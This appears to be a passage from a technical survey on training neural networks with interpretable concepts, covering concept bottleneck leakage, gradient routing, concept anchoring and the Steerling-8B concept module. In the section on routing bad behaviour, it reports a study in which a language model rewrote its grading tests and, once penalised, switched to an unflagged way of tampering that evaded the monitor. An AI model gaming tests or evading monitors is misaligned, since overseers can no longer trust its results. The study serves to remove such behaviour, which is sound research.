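In Parisini and colleagues' tests, models with yes-or-no concept values and independent training leaked least, with both leakage scores close to zero on every dataset. Raising the concept weight in joint models reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Some models learned the task badly or leaked more when the weight exceeded about 10.

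Restricting a model to its named concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, compared with 73.3% for a model with a side channel.

#### Side channels

Adding unlabelled units does not ensure that the missing information goes into them. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three unrelated concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two were present, and labelled only two of them. When those two agree, they determine the answer. When they differ, a guess is right half the time, so their true labels allow at most 75% accuracy. A joint model with two units exceeded 90%, so its units also carried information about the third concept. An added unlabelled unit did not reliably learn that concept,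 which could still be predicted from the labelled units. Concept whitening had a similar weakness on handwritten digits. It made the axes uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict every concept from any axis, because uncorrelated values can depend on each other in other ways.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign when the concept list is incomplete. For that, the unlabelled part must hold what the list misses, while information about each listed concept must stay in the value that people overwrite. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss computed with every predicted concept replaced by its true label.

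The 73.3% model used this term and had 500 unlabelled units beside its 22 concept units. On average, 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the independent model, compared with only 2.0 without the term. This is good evidence that the output layer uses the named concepts, but those concepts don't explain the whole prediction.

People usually correct only a few concepts, and this can still increase the task loss. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained side-channel models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 slightly lowered the average task loss. But in 91% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections.

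A likely reason is that the output layer learns to rely on particular combinations of concept values and side-channel values, including the concept units' usual mistakes. Correcting a concept without changing the side channel breaks the combination. Verghese and colleagues added a loss term that penalises corrections that worsen the prediction. The share of harmful orders fell to 51%, and the average worst increase in loss fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed near 78%.

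#### Concept embeddings

A concept embedding model computes two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. If the vectors are (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the probability is 0.75, the next layer receives 0.75 × (2, 1) + 0.25 × (0, 3) = (1.5, 1.5). The model computes new vectors for every input, and the concept loss constrains only the probability, so the vectors can carry almost any other information about the input.

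Parisini and colleagues cite a finding that removing up to 90% of the bird attributes from training left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own tests, stronger concept supervision made each vector carry more information about the other concepts.

These models often improve when people correct their predicted concepts, but that doesn't show that each unit carries only the concept it is named for. During training, developers replace some predicted concepts with true labels, which selects the vector matching each label. On two of five datasets, that vector had come to hold more information about the answer than the other vector. An expert's correction may therefore help by selecting the vector with more information about the answer.

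#### Penalties

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the usual concept loss requires a unit to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. They add a penalty that pulls the unit's raw output towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

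In the newspaper example, 0.71 and 0.79 correspond to raw outputs of about 0.90 and 1.32. With this noise, a later layer could tell match reports from club finances only about 59% of the time, and widening the gap between the outputs would increase the penalty. If the task needs the distinction and no other unit represents it, accuracy has to fall.

Other penalties, such as the opposing classifier in CB-LLM and the independence loss in Steerling-8B, reduce the overlap between named units and a side channel. But real concepts are often related, and penalising all dependence can remove those relationships too. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising shared information only where people believe the concepts are independent.

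### Incomplete concept lists

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse, but the two problems are separate. Mahinpei and colleagues found that units carried information about one another's concepts even when all three concepts had labels. A model with no leakage can still lack a concept its task requires.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so a strict bottleneck would make poor recommendations. If the bottleneck leaks, its "tumour grade" unit might also store signs of spread, and a doctor who corrected the grade could erase that information.

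To check whether a list of concepts is complete, Parisini and colleagues train a flexible classifier on the true concept values. The classifier reached 100% accuracy with all 112 bird attributes and 84% with a set of 22. This suggests that missing attributes explain only part of Espinosa Zarlenga's 47.6% figure, and that mistakes in predicting the listed attributes explain much of the rest. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

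### Concept frustration

An unlisted concept can also conflict with the listed ones. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who knows only the concepts of distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving farther from the other. Going deeper into the Earth can shorten both distances, which the traveller can't explain without a concept of depth.

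A hidden concept is called frustrating when its relationships with two listed concepts contradict the relationship between those two. In news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment are negatively correlated, but emotional intensity is positively correlated with both. The product of those two positive signs is positive, which contradicts the negative correlation between the sentiments, so the three concepts form a frustrated set.

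The effect on accuracy is easiest to see with one listed and one unlisted concept. Let a and b be their weights in the score that decides the answer, and ρ their covariance. The listed concept has a variance of 1, and s is the standard deviation of the part of the score that it can't predict. In Parisini and colleagues' simplified statistical model, the best accuracy from the listed concept alone is

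accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan(|a + ρb| / s)

If a, b and s are all 1, accuracy is 81% when ρ is 0.5, 75% when ρ is 0 and 65% when ρ is −0.5. In this case, accuracy is therefore lower when the hidden concept works against the listed evidence than when it is unrelated to it.

To detect frustration, the researchers train three models on the same activations. A concept bottleneck gives a direction for each listed concept, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives candidate directions for unlisted ones. The researchers use the third model, an ordinary classifier, to find which directions affect the answer when the classifier is nearly undecided, and they weight their similarity measure accordingly. For each pair of listed concepts, they look for SAE features whose signs conflict with the pair. The score is the largest product of a feature's similarities to the two concepts, so similarities of 0.6 and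 0.5 give 0.3.

On 600 synthetic datasets, frustration between concepts lowered the bottleneck's accuracy and distorted the relationships between its concepts. The ordinary classifier did about as well with frustrated concepts as with mutually reinforcing ones. The weighted score detected frustration, but a plain comparison of angles did not detect it reliably.

The researchers also ran tests on sarcasm in 28,000 headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. In both cases, adding a third concept whose correlations conflicted with the original two lowered the score for the original pair. The statistical evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.049 over ten splits of the data. The researchers also knew about the conflict when they chose the third concept, so these tests don't show that the method can discover a missing concept that nobody has named.

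## How can a few chosen concepts be placed inside an ordinary network?

Developers who care about only a few concepts can give those concepts a known place inside the network and leave the rest free, without needing a full bottleneck. As with a side channel, the free part may also hold copies of the chosen concepts, in which case deleting the known place may change very little. Researchers have tried fixing the value of certain coordinates, the direction of a concept, the weights that learn it, and its role in the computation.

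### Feature flags

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) used Phi-3-Mini, a trained language model with 3.8 billion weights, 32 layers and a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions. They reserved 16 of those dimensions as flags for five topics (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming), with one to four neighbouring dimensions per topic. A topic's dimensions should hold a fixed positive value when the model's answer draws on that topic, and zero otherwise.

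Other language models wrote the training data, about 100 million tokens in 50,000 texts. Ye and Cui assigned each text a random subset of the five topics and used that subset as its labels. They then trained all of the model's weights in two stages.

1. They wrote the correct values into the 16 dimensions at every layer, so that the model could learn to use the flags before it had to produce them.
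2. They stopped supplying the values and added a position loss, which penalises the model when its own values differ from the correct ones. The weight on this loss rose gradually.

The position loss is a concept loss applied at every layer:

position loss = average over layers of [ average over flag dimensions of (h − t)² ]

Here h is the value in a flag dimension and t is its target. If three flag dimensions have targets of 5, 5 and 0 but hold 4, 3 and 1, the squared errors are 1, 4 and 1, and that layer contributes their mean, 2. After training, the flags were reliable from layer 5 onward. They were less reliable in earlier layers, probably because those layers did not yet represent the topic.

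#### Does the model depend on the flags?

Ye and Cui argue that a second copy of a topic wastes space in the residual stream, so training gradually removes it. To test this, they trained linear probes to detect each topic at layer 10. They gave the original model's probes all 3,072 dimensions and the retrained model's probes only the 3,056 outside the flags.

| Topic | Original model | Retrained model, outside the flags |
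|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Cats | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Animals | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Average of the five | 82.3% | 71.9% |
| Finance (no flag) | 87.0% | 85.4% |

The small drop for finance suggests that most of the loss is specific to the flagged topics. But a lot of information about those topics remains outside the flags. If each topic appears in half of the texts, guessing gives 50%, and the probes keep about two thirds of their average lead over guessing. For programming, they keep about nine tenths. The table suggests that the other copies were partly erased, but a probe can't show whether later layers still use what is left.

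Overwriting the flags is a more direct test. Ye and Cui set them to chosen values at every layer and asked the model for a funny story. With "animals" and "dogs" on, the model wrote about a dog called Rover. Turning "dogs" off but leaving "animals" on produced a story about an owl and a squirrel, and turning on "programming" as well as both animal flags produced one about a dog that learned to code. Later layers clearly respond to the flags, but the main evidence is four completions of one prompt, so it isn't clear how often this kind of steering works.

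The flags could have this effect even if other copies survive. In the first stage, the values that Ye and Cui supplied probably carried information about upcoming words. If the model gives the word "dog" a probability of 0.1 without the flag and 0.6 with it, using the flag lowers the loss on that word from 2.30 to 0.51. Ordinary next-token training therefore rewards later layers for using the flags, so Ye and Cui's claim that nothing in the procedure requires the model to use them understates the incentive to do so in the first stage.

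With five topics, the model became only slightly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16 with 16 flag dimensions, to 12.04 with 64, and to 12.22 with 128. At about three dimensions per topic, 128 dimensions have room for some 40 topics, so this method would make predictions much worse long before it covered everything a language model writes about.

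### Sparse Concept Anchoring

The flags needed topic labels for every training text. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) labels only a tiny share of the examples and fixes a direction v for the concept instead of a value. The method divides each hidden activation by its length, so that every activation z lies on a sphere of radius one, and then adds some of the following terms to the loss.

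| Term | Formula | Applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z·v | Labelled examples | Pulls them towards v |
| Subspace | Sum of squared entries of z outside the chosen dimensions | Labelled examples | Pulls them into those dimensions |
| Separation | Average of (zᵢ·zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over pairs in a batch | All examples | Stops them from clustering |
| Repulsion from a direction | max(0, z·v) | All examples | Pushes them away from v |
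| Repulsion from dimensions | Sum of squared entries of z inside the reserved dimensions | All examples | Keeps those dimensions clear |

Suppose v is (1, 0, 0, 0) and a labelled example has the activation (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0). The anchor term is 0.2. A subspace term for the first two dimensions is zero, because the activation lies within them. Repulsion from v is 0.8, and repulsion from the first dimension is 0.64. The separation term has a large exponent, so it has almost no effect except on near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 contributes 0.00003.

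#### Removing red from a colour network

Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The inputs were colours, given as amounts of red, green and blue, and the compressed activations had four or five dimensions. They anchored red to the first dimension and deliberately made the labels noisy, labelling pure red only 8% of the time and similar colours less often.

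On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples (about 0.09%) had a "red" label. But the training examples were drawn repeatedly from only 512 colours. Each colour came up about 188 times, so pure red alone received about 15 labels. Text is far more varied, so a similar share of labels may not be enough for it.

The researchers removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the part of the activation that points towards red while the network is running:

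z′ = z − (z·v)v

This changes (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) to (0, 0.6, 0, 0). Weight ablation permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to the red dimension or read from it.

Fraser and Wielopolski calculated how large the error for pure red, (1, 0, 0), should be after suppression and after ablation. The error is the squared difference averaged over the three channels. If suppression makes the network output middle grey, every channel is off by 0.5, so the error is 0.25. If ablation makes it output a random colour, the expected error is one third. The error for every colour in the table was zero before either change.

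| | Expected error for red | Measured error for red | Measured error for cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, no repulsion | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Ablation, no repulsion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Suppression, with repulsion | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Ablation, with repulsion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The measured errors for red are close to the expected ones, which depend on the assumptions about grey and random colours and are not upper limits. The damage to cyan shows that an anchor alone doesn't make ablation safe. The network had used the negative half of the red axis for cyan, the opposite of red. Ablation deletes both halves of the axis, while suppression acts only on the positive half. In the second design, the repulsion terms cleared the axis early in training, and the anchor term then pulled red onto the empty axis.

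These results are also best cases, because Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each design, shortlisted those with the best trade-offs between reconstruction, organisation and selectivity, and reported the most selective one. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. Across all the runs, R² averaged 0.95 for suppression, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.86 for ablation, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so suppression was much more consistent between runs than ablation.

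The training also took careful tuning. The researchers found no fixed weights for the loss terms that worked well, so they had to change the weights during training.

#### Anchoring red in a transformer

*Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring* (2026), a project page on the research-funding site Manifund, contains Fraser's reports on the next step. Fraser trained small transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple", using 216 colours. Only about 0.12% of the equations had a label, which applied to the whole equation and didn't indicate which token was red. A label for a passage of ordinary text, such as "this paragraph is about proteins", would have the same limitation.

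At first, the anchor term pulled every token in a labelled equation equally, and all the colours drifted towards the red direction. Repulsion reduced the drift. Fraser also replaced the plain average over tokens with a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on tokens already close to the anchor. For example, if the five tokens of an equation have anchor losses of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.9, a plain average gives the first token 20% of the weight. A soft minimum with a sharpness of 5 gives it 89%.

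With these changes, the pull settled on the red token, whether it came before or after the plus sign. Similar colours were partly aligned with the anchor, and unrelated ones were nearly perpendicular to it. Accuracy on the equations was essentially unchanged.

Fraser has not yet reported steering results for these transformers. The latest update, from the third quarter of 2026, lists suppression as the next step. The colour autoencoders can't show whether suppression will work in a transformer, because all their inputs pass through one small layer. In a transformer, later layers might recover red from another token through attention, or from a copy elsewhere in the residual stream. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), a summary of the autoencoder work, lists such bypasses as an open question.

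### Gradient routing

Anchoring shapes activations, and gradient descent finds the weights that produce them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead uses labels to decide which weights each example can update. The network runs as usual on every example, but during the update a mask multiplies the gradients. Where the mask is zero, the example doesn't change that part of the network.

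Suppose a model's output is (a + b) times its input, where b is the reserved weight. The input is 1, the right answer is 3, and the weights start at a = 1 and b = 0. With the same step size as in the earlier gradient descent example, ordinary training gives a = 1.4 and b = 0.4. If a label routes the example to b, only b changes, to 0.4. Deleting b then removes everything the model learned directly from that example.

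#### Routing "California" to one dimension

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights from scratch. Whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradients through every residual dimension except one in layers 6 to 18. After training, they ranked the output words by how strongly their vectors pointed along that dimension. Various forms of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida, Arizona and Sacramento, although they had blocked gradients only for "California". Adding a single number to the dimension steered the model towards text about California, though here too the evidence is a set of sample completions.

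Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data "absorption" and suggest that it happens in three steps. Routing a few examples creates useful features in the reserved part. Those features are also active on related unlabeled examples, where they reduce the error. The other weights then have less error to correct, so they don't learn the same features.

Absorption is the main reason to use gradient routing instead of removing labelled data before training. If a filter misses a document, the whole network learns from it. With routing, the reserved part may absorb much of what the network learns from that document.

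#### Damage from deleting the reserved part

The largest model in this first study had 0.7 billion weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on text about dangerous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion at first damaged the whole model. They repaired the model by training it briefly on general text, then retrained it on two examples of the biology text. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original on the biology text and 0.03 above on general text.

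The two-weight model shows one way this damage can arise. Suppose b is 0.4 and an ordinary example, with a right answer of 3, now trains only a. The error reaches zero at a = 2.6, because b supplies the other 0.4. Deleting b leaves an output of 2.6, whereas a model that had never seen the routed example would have reached 3. For a simplified two-layer network, *Memorization Sinks* (2025) gives a lower bound on the distance between a model after such a deletion and one that never saw the example.

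*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by setting the reserved weights to zero whenever the model trains on data known to be harmless. In the example, b would then be zero and a would reach 3. The paper also masks weight gradients directly, whereas the original method masked activation gradients and let some updates through.

They measured leakage by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish routed to the reserved weights. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. Larger models leaked less, but the models tested had only 8 to 64 million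 weights.

Shilov and colleagues then removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn it, as many as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. After RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted text, relearning took only 50 steps. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%.

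#### Larger models and separate modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each sensitive subject a small module, so developers can switch subjects on or off for different users of one model. A general module is always active. Training text on a subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes updates the general weights too. Updating the general weights improves the model's command of the subject but separates the subject less cleanly.

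They compared this with training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects. In a test on children's stories, they scored each topic by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. Stories about alien encounters scored 0.99 with their module on. Stories about deadlines scored 0.61 with their module off, and 0.65 in a model trained without any deadline stories. Even perfect filtering can leave much of a capability in place, because the model can learn most of the same things from the remaining stories.

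Roland and colleagues also separated virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp in a model with 800 million weights. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the modular approach performed about as well as filtering the training data, and both methods removed more of the unwanted capability in larger models. One training run covered five combinations of subjects, using a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models.

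All of these methods require pretraining from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The method has four main steps:

1. Copy the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, and weaken the originals.
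2. Train further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text runs without the copies and updates only the original experts.
3. Train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
4. Delete the copies, then apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion weights, lowered its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less than 3 points. After the RMU step, the model scored 32.4% on the biology test, and further training on 250 million tokens raised this to 42.8%. A model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

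In Jin and colleagues' pipeline, developers reattach the removable experts for this further training and delete them again before release. The comparison therefore supports using the method during a developer's own training, but it is weaker evidence about outsiders fine-tuning the public model, which no longer has the removable experts to absorb the updates.

#### Routing bad behaviour

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) route a behaviour instead of a subject. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns reward, which can include cheating. A monitor can flag some of the cheating, and developers usually lower the reward for those attempts.

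In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and it could also rewrite the test that checked the answer. The monitor caught the model only when it replaced the test with one that always passes. When Ward and colleagues penalised these replacements, the model stopped making them but learned to delete a rule from the test instead. It did this in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor never flagged it.

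Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. When an attempt was flagged as cheating, they updated only the set to delete and left the reward unchanged. For all other attempts, they updated both sets. They also trained the set to keep on separate coding tasks that allowed no cheating, so that it would work on its own.

After deletion, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts after deletion, which is good evidence that the routing made the difference. The largest model tested with reinforcement learning had 8 billion weights, but a similar effect appeared in a 32-billion-weight model trained on recorded attempts.

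### Interchange intervention training

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fixes a hidden activation's role in the computation but not its values. Developers first write a causal model of the task, a small program whose intermediate variables have known meanings. They assign one of those variables to part of a hidden layer. Training then swaps that part's activations between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as it would in the program.

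Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the program first computes S, the sum of the first two. For the input 1 + 2 + 3, S is 3, and for 4 + 5 + 6, S is 9. The training procedure runs the network on both inputs and copies the activations assigned to S from the second run into the first. With S changed to 9 and the third number still 3, the program outputs 12, so 12 is the network's target. If the network gives 12 a probability of 0.2, the loss for this swap is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Gradient descent lowers this loss along with the ordinary task loss.

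This penalises two problems that the other methods can leave in place. If later layers use another copy of the sum, the output stays near 6 and the loss is high. If the assigned part also carries the third number and later layers read it from there, the output moves towards 15, which also raises the loss. Extra information can remain in the activation, but it can't affect the output on the tested swaps without adding to the loss.

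Geiger and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In one, an image shows four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three is the answer. The other two were following navigation instructions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The method outperformed both data augmentation and training the hidden layer to predict the variables directly. People can write the structure of all three tasks as a program, but they can't do this for open-ended writing, so developers could use the method only for the parts of a language model's work that they can specify exactly.

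### Comparing the four methods

| | What training fixes | What people must supply | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature flags | The value of chosen coordinates | Topic labels for every training text | 3.8 billion weights |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | The direction of a concept | Noisy labels for about 0.1% of examples | A small transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream; steering only in colour autoencoders |
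| Gradient routing | The weights that labelled data may update | Labels for some words, documents or attempts | At least 35 billion weights |
| Interchange intervention training | The causal role of a hidden activation | A program for the task and pairs of inputs | About the size of BERT, a language model with roughly 110 million weights |

Gradient routing has the strongest evidence at scale, but it usually produces neurons that people can delete, not ones they can read directly. The neurons reserved for virology, for example, have no prescribed values, so someone still has to interpret their activity on a given sentence. A flag is easy to read, and an anchored direction measures how strongly a concept is present, but neither guarantees that the rest of the network lacks the same information.

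The methods could complement one another. Developers could route a subject to a few reserved dimensions and use an anchor term to give those dimensions a readable direction. They could then swap activations between inputs to test whether later layers use those dimensions.

None of these experiments fixed many concepts at once. Ye and Cui labelled five topics, and Fraser and Wielopolski anchored at most two concepts in one network. Roland and colleagues fixed the most, giving each of 20 categories of children's stories its own module.

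## Can a language model be pretrained on tens of thousands of predefined concepts?

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion weights, built by Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable AI models. Its training objective included 33,732 predefined concepts from the start of pretraining. Guide Labs described the model in a release post, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), and Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company, later published a full account of the training. Supervision at this scale requires labels for more than a trillion tokens, far more than people could write, and a side channel for everything the labels miss.

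### How Atlas labelled the text

Guide Labs produced the labels with a pipeline called Atlas, which has three stages.

1. Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million sample documents into 44 million chunks, most of them about a paragraph long. A language model with 24 billion weights, Mistral-Small, attached 10 to 15 free-form tags to each chunk, covering matters such as its topic, purpose and tone.
2. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that tags like "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall together. Mistral scored the coherence of each cluster, and they dropped about 17,000. Mistral then named the rest, and they merged near-duplicates until about 33,600 concepts remained.
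3. They trained a smaller classifier on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

The researchers added their own lists of about 80 tones, 38 kinds of demographic reference and 8 categories relevant to AI alignment. The topics follow the mix of text in the sample, so 38% of them are scientific and more than 3,700 come from mathematics. The library covers geometry and algebra in much more detail than the behaviour safety researchers would want to monitor.

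The labels became less accurate at each stage. Mistral rated how well samples of them fitted their chunks, on a scale from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts averaged 3.50, and the classifier's predictions, which Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 as a success, although their instructions to the judge define 2 as a weak or tangential connection. Mistral also wrote the original tags, so its ratings are not independent evidence. People who rated labels for a sample of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 higher than Mistral's.

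Some labels apply to so many passages that they reveal little about any one of them, even when they are correct. Guide Labs later used an improved version of Atlas to label a public dataset of educational web pages, and "matter-of-fact" applied to 84% of the chunks.

#### The human study

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept c, they listed the words w with the highest lift:

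lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "hive" makes up 0.2% of the words in chunks labelled "beekeeping" and 0.001% of words overall, its lift is the ratio of the two, 200. Nine people saw lists of high-lift words for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names, and wrote their own names for them. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

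Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where each name came from.

| Name shown | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 |
| Name of another concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the subject tree | 2.08 |

The Atlas names clearly beat the wrong names, so the raters were not just approving anything plausible. Their lead over human names is less informative, because Mistral had named each cluster from 50 to 100 tags, while the people had only the word list. The study also covered only 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the library. It tested whether names fit lists of words, not whether the classifier assigned those names to the right chunks.

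### Splitting the hidden activation

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to predict tokens hidden behind a mask symbol rather than the next token. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the masks within a block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because concepts often span a phrase. The model also learns in training that a mask stands for an unknown token, so researchers can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a mask.

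The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. It splits the final hidden activation h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, comes from the 33,732 predefined concepts. One small network gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, the module multiplies that activation by the concept's learned direction, and k̂ is the sum of these products. The module computes the unknown part, û, the same way from 101,196 additional unlabeled units. The residual, ε, is what remains after subtracting both from h.

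The output layer scores each possible token y by multiplying h by a vector W_y. Multiplication distributes over the sum, so the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

In an invented two-dimensional example, the final activation is (2, 1.5) and the vector for the word "butter" is (2, 1).

| Part | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Cooking", active at 0.8, direction (1, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 |
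| "France", active at 0.5, direction (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Unknown part | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.6 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.4) | 1.4 |
| Total | (2, 1.5) | 5.5 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the split involves no approximation, but this is because the residual makes up any difference. The split would be just as exact if the concept directions were random. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the named parts represent the concepts they are named after, and how much of the score they account for.

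The residual also affects the result of editing a concept. Suppose a user sets "cooking" to zero in this example. If the module keeps the old residual, the score for "butter" falls by 2.0, to 3.5. If it recalculates the residual from the same h, the new residual includes the removed vector and the score stays at 5.5.

Removing the residual would prevent this, and Madsen and colleagues tried it in a model with about 1.5 billion weights. The loss was clearly worse throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They kept the residual but randomly dropped it out at a rate of 10% during pretraining, so that the model would rely on it less.

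People have to work out afterwards what the unknown units represent, as they do with SAE features. According to Guide Labs, one unknown unit responds to British spelling, another to "you" in six languages and another to broken Unicode characters.

### Four losses and teacher forcing

Training minimizes the sum of four equally weighted losses. One is the usual language-model loss for predicting hidden tokens, and the other three shape the concept module.

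#### Concept loss

Atlas labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token. The module therefore combines its activations across the chunk's masked tokens with an OR rule, which gives the probability that the concept appears at least once:

chunk probability = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If a concept has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, the chunk probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the chunk has the label, the loss for this concept is −ln 0.64, or 0.45. If it doesn't, the loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. Raising only the largest activation to 0.9 would increase the chunk probability to 0.93, so a high activation at one token is enough to make the chunk probability high.

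Many faint activations can also produce a chunk probability close to the one in the example. A hundred tokens with an activation of 0.01 each give 0.63, so the loss alone doesn't force the model to find the words that express a concept.

#### Reconstruction loss

This loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the directions of the concepts that Atlas marks as present. A closer match leaves a smaller residual. The loss updates only the unknown part, so it doesn't directly change the transformer or the named concepts.

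#### Independence loss

The unknown part could simply copy the known one, as a side channel can. To discourage that, the independence loss penalises linear dependence between them:

independence loss = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(n − 1))

Φ and Ψ contain the known and unknown parts at n masked tokens, with their averages subtracted, and d is the number of dimensions. With one dimension and four tokens, if the known and unknown values are both 1, 1, −1 and −1, the loss is 4²/3, or about 5.3. If the unknown values are instead 1, −1, 1 and −1, their products with the known values sum to zero, so the loss is zero.

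As with concept whitening, a loss of zero would not rule out non-linear dependence. The loss also depends on the size of the activations, so it is hard to compare between models whose activations differ in size. For example, doubling all the values in the first case multiplies the loss by 16 but leaves their correlations unchanged.

#### Teacher forcing

Early in training, the predicted concepts were mostly wrong, so teacher forcing replaced the predicted known part with one built from the Atlas labels before it reached the output layer. The probability of replacement started at 1 and fell to 0.5 by the middle of pretraining. Teacher forcing also replaced the predicted unknown part with its reconstruction target, on a similar schedule.

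Teacher forcing also reduces leakage, as independent training does in a bottleneck. In a test on the smaller model, the probability of teacher forcing was allowed to fall to zero. Accuracy stayed the same, but the concept directions matched their names much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

### The built-in metrics

Madsen and colleagues track the concept module with four metrics. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss, measured on text held out from training, and the other two are new.

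**Concept contribution** adds the absolute sizes of the known and unknown contributions to a token's score, then divides by that sum plus the absolute size of the residual. In the "butter" example it is (2.5 + 1.6) / 5.5, or 0.75. The unnamed units count as concepts here, so the metric could be close to 1 even if the named ones contributed nothing. It also ignores cancellation between contributions. If the known part adds 5, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 0.91, although the residual accounts for the whole net score.

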